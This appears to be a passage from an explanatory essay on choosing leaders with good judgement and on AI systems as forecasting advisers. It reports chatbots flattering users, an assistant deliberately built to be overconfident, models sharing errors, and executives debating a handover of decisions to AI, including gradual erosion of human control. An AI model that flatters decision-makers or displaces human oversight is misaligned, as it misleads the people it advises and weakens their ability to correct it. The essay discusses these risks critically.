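As with embryos, M depends on the number of candidates. It is 1.16 for five and 2.25 for fifty. r is the correlation between the interview score and actual judgement.

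| Candidates | Correlation | Average gain (standard deviations) | Share of candidates that someone at this level would outrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 64% |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 76% |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 91% |

Doubling the correlation helps about as much as considering 50 candidates instead of five. This assumes that the extra 45 are as good on average as the first five, so a board that already interviews the most promising people would gain less from a longer list.

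The superforecasters show that selecting for judgement can work. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two more years after the first year. If their early success had been luck, they would have fallen back towards the average in the second year. But they had each other as teammates, so their scores don't reflect selection alone.

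A board could ask its candidates for 100 forecasts and wait a few months for the results. But boards also need someone who can raise money and keep the staff. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, and he returned as CEO within days after staff and investors backed him. Interviews may favor the wrong people, because confident candidates make a good impression, while the most certain officials in Friedman's study tended to be the least accurate.

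Voters have even less evidence to judge candidates by. Parties narrow the choice to a few candidates, and most people vote mainly on party or on how life has been going. An incumbent's record is largely luck, as Easterly and Pennings found for economic growth. Elections also serve other purposes, such as letting people remove a government peacefully. Few voters would accept a forecasting test that kept their candidate off the ballot.

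Founder control involves hardly any selection once the company exists. Nobody compared Mark Zuckerberg or Anthropic's founders with fifty other candidates before they took control. Market competition determined which companies succeeded, and it can reward overconfidence. Suppose 1,000 people each start a company believing it has a 50 percent chance of success, when the real chance is 5 percent. People who judged the odds correctly may never have started one. About 50 of the 1,000 will succeed, and all 50 will have reason to think their confidence was justified.

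Selecting advisers this way would be easier, since nobody at the top would have to give up power. A president could appoint forecasters with excellent records next month, but would still have to listen to them, and that depends partly on the president's own judgement.

### Advice from AI systems

AI systems can advise every decision-maker at once, and they were already fairly good forecasters in 2025. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models could match the site's average user but fell short of expert forecasters. In December 2025, *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* reported mixed evidence. Models approached or exceeded human performance in some studies, but human experts won a public tournament by a significant margin. Models have improved a lot since then,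 so these results probably understate how well today's systems forecast.

How much advice improves decisions depends partly on how people use it. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with help from a language model. Those with an advanced model were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions. One of the advanced assistants was designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen, but it helped too. Perhaps people ignored its worst advice, or any detailed discussion was better than an unaided guess.

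*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports a trial for the *Harvard Business Review* in which nearly 300 managers and executives predicted Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

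The increase in confidence is the more worrying result. Everyone predicted the price of the same share, so the optimists might have been more accurate if Nvidia had done unusually well that month. One share price is not enough to show that AI advice generally makes executives less accurate, but a fluent answer with many reasons plausibly makes people surer than they should be.

An AI adviser can also flatter. Companies train models partly on the answers people prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it made the chatbot too flattering. Powerful people already get plenty of agreement from staff who want to keep their jobs, so a flattering AI adviser may do more harm in a president's office than elsewhere.

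If many decision-makers use the same few models, they may all make the same mistake. Suppose an official is right 70 percent of the time and an AI system 80 percent, and their errors are unrelated. They judge each question separately, and when they disagree, a second official who is also right 70 percent of the time decides. The group is right about 83 percent of the time, better than any of its members. But if the second official just asks the same AI system, the group always ends up with the AI's answer and is right only 80 percent of the time. The officials then add no accuracy, although two people appear to have checked the answer.

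Using models from different companies helps only if they make different errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) put 568 Metaculus questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also used questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch to study whether AI errors had spread to human forecasters. Its subtitle, *Correlated AI Forecasting Errors and the Limits of Bias Transmission*, suggests that the models shared errors but that people didn't simply absorb them. A minister who consults one system all day may be easier to mislead than forecasters on a public site, who can see what many other people think.

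The company that supplies the advice may also have a stake in the decision. An official who asks Claude whether to regulate Anthropic is much like one who asks an oil company's consultant about a carbon tax. The answer may be honest, but the official can't easily tell. Comparing answers from several companies' models would help with a question about one company, such as whether to ban its newest product, but would help less with a law that every AI company opposes.

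### Whether advice narrows the gap

AI advice could narrow or widen the gap between good and poor decision-makers, depending on how they use it. Suppose that without help, Ines chooses correctly 75 percent of the time and Paul 55 percent, while an AI adviser is right 80 percent of the time.

| How they use the advice | Ines | Paul | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses it | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
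| Both always follow it | 80% | 80% | None |
| Ines catches half its errors, Paul always follows it | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Ines catches half its errors, Paul accepts only what he already believed | 90% | 55% | 35 points |

If all leaders follow good advice, their own ability matters less and they become more replaceable. But choosing the right leader matters more than before if some can recognise bad advice and others ignore good advice.

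The trials don't show which is more likely. Volunteers using an AI assistant for a forecasting task have little reason to resist its answer, but a head of government can choose the question, ask it in a leading way and ignore an unwelcome reply. So AI advice will probably narrow the gap on routine forecasts but may widen it on decisions that involve a leader's pride or career.

### Handing over the decision

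If an AI system's judgement becomes much better than any person's, requiring human approval might only make its decisions worse. AI executives argued publicly in November 2026 about whether people should then let it decide. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars are statistically safer than human drivers.

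Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, who had told the *New York Times* in February that people would want to "turn it over" to AI when lives and safety were at stake. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Sam Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* event. Neither named Anthropic.

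On the day the Axios article appeared, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. He said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks.

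In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with that criticism, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). These companies all sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, and these executives all had commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before.

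The executives disagree less than the headlines suggest, since Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject letting AI govern. The comparison with cars works only where people can count failures, as they can with crashes. Nobody has thousands of past treaties or superintelligence projects to show whether an AI system would handle them better than a president.

Tasks can also be hard to distinguish from governing. Deciding which patient a hospital should treat first may be a task, but setting the rule for every hospital in a country is much closer to government. People can also lose control without voting to give it up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human influence over the economy, culture and the state could erode step by step as AI replaces human work and thought. In July 2025, Altman described a similar fear that society might come to rely on systems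 it "can't really understand" (The Washington Times, 2025). An executive who approves all 200 of an AI system's recommendations in a year, because nobody at the company can check them, keeps the formal authority to refuse but has little control in practice.
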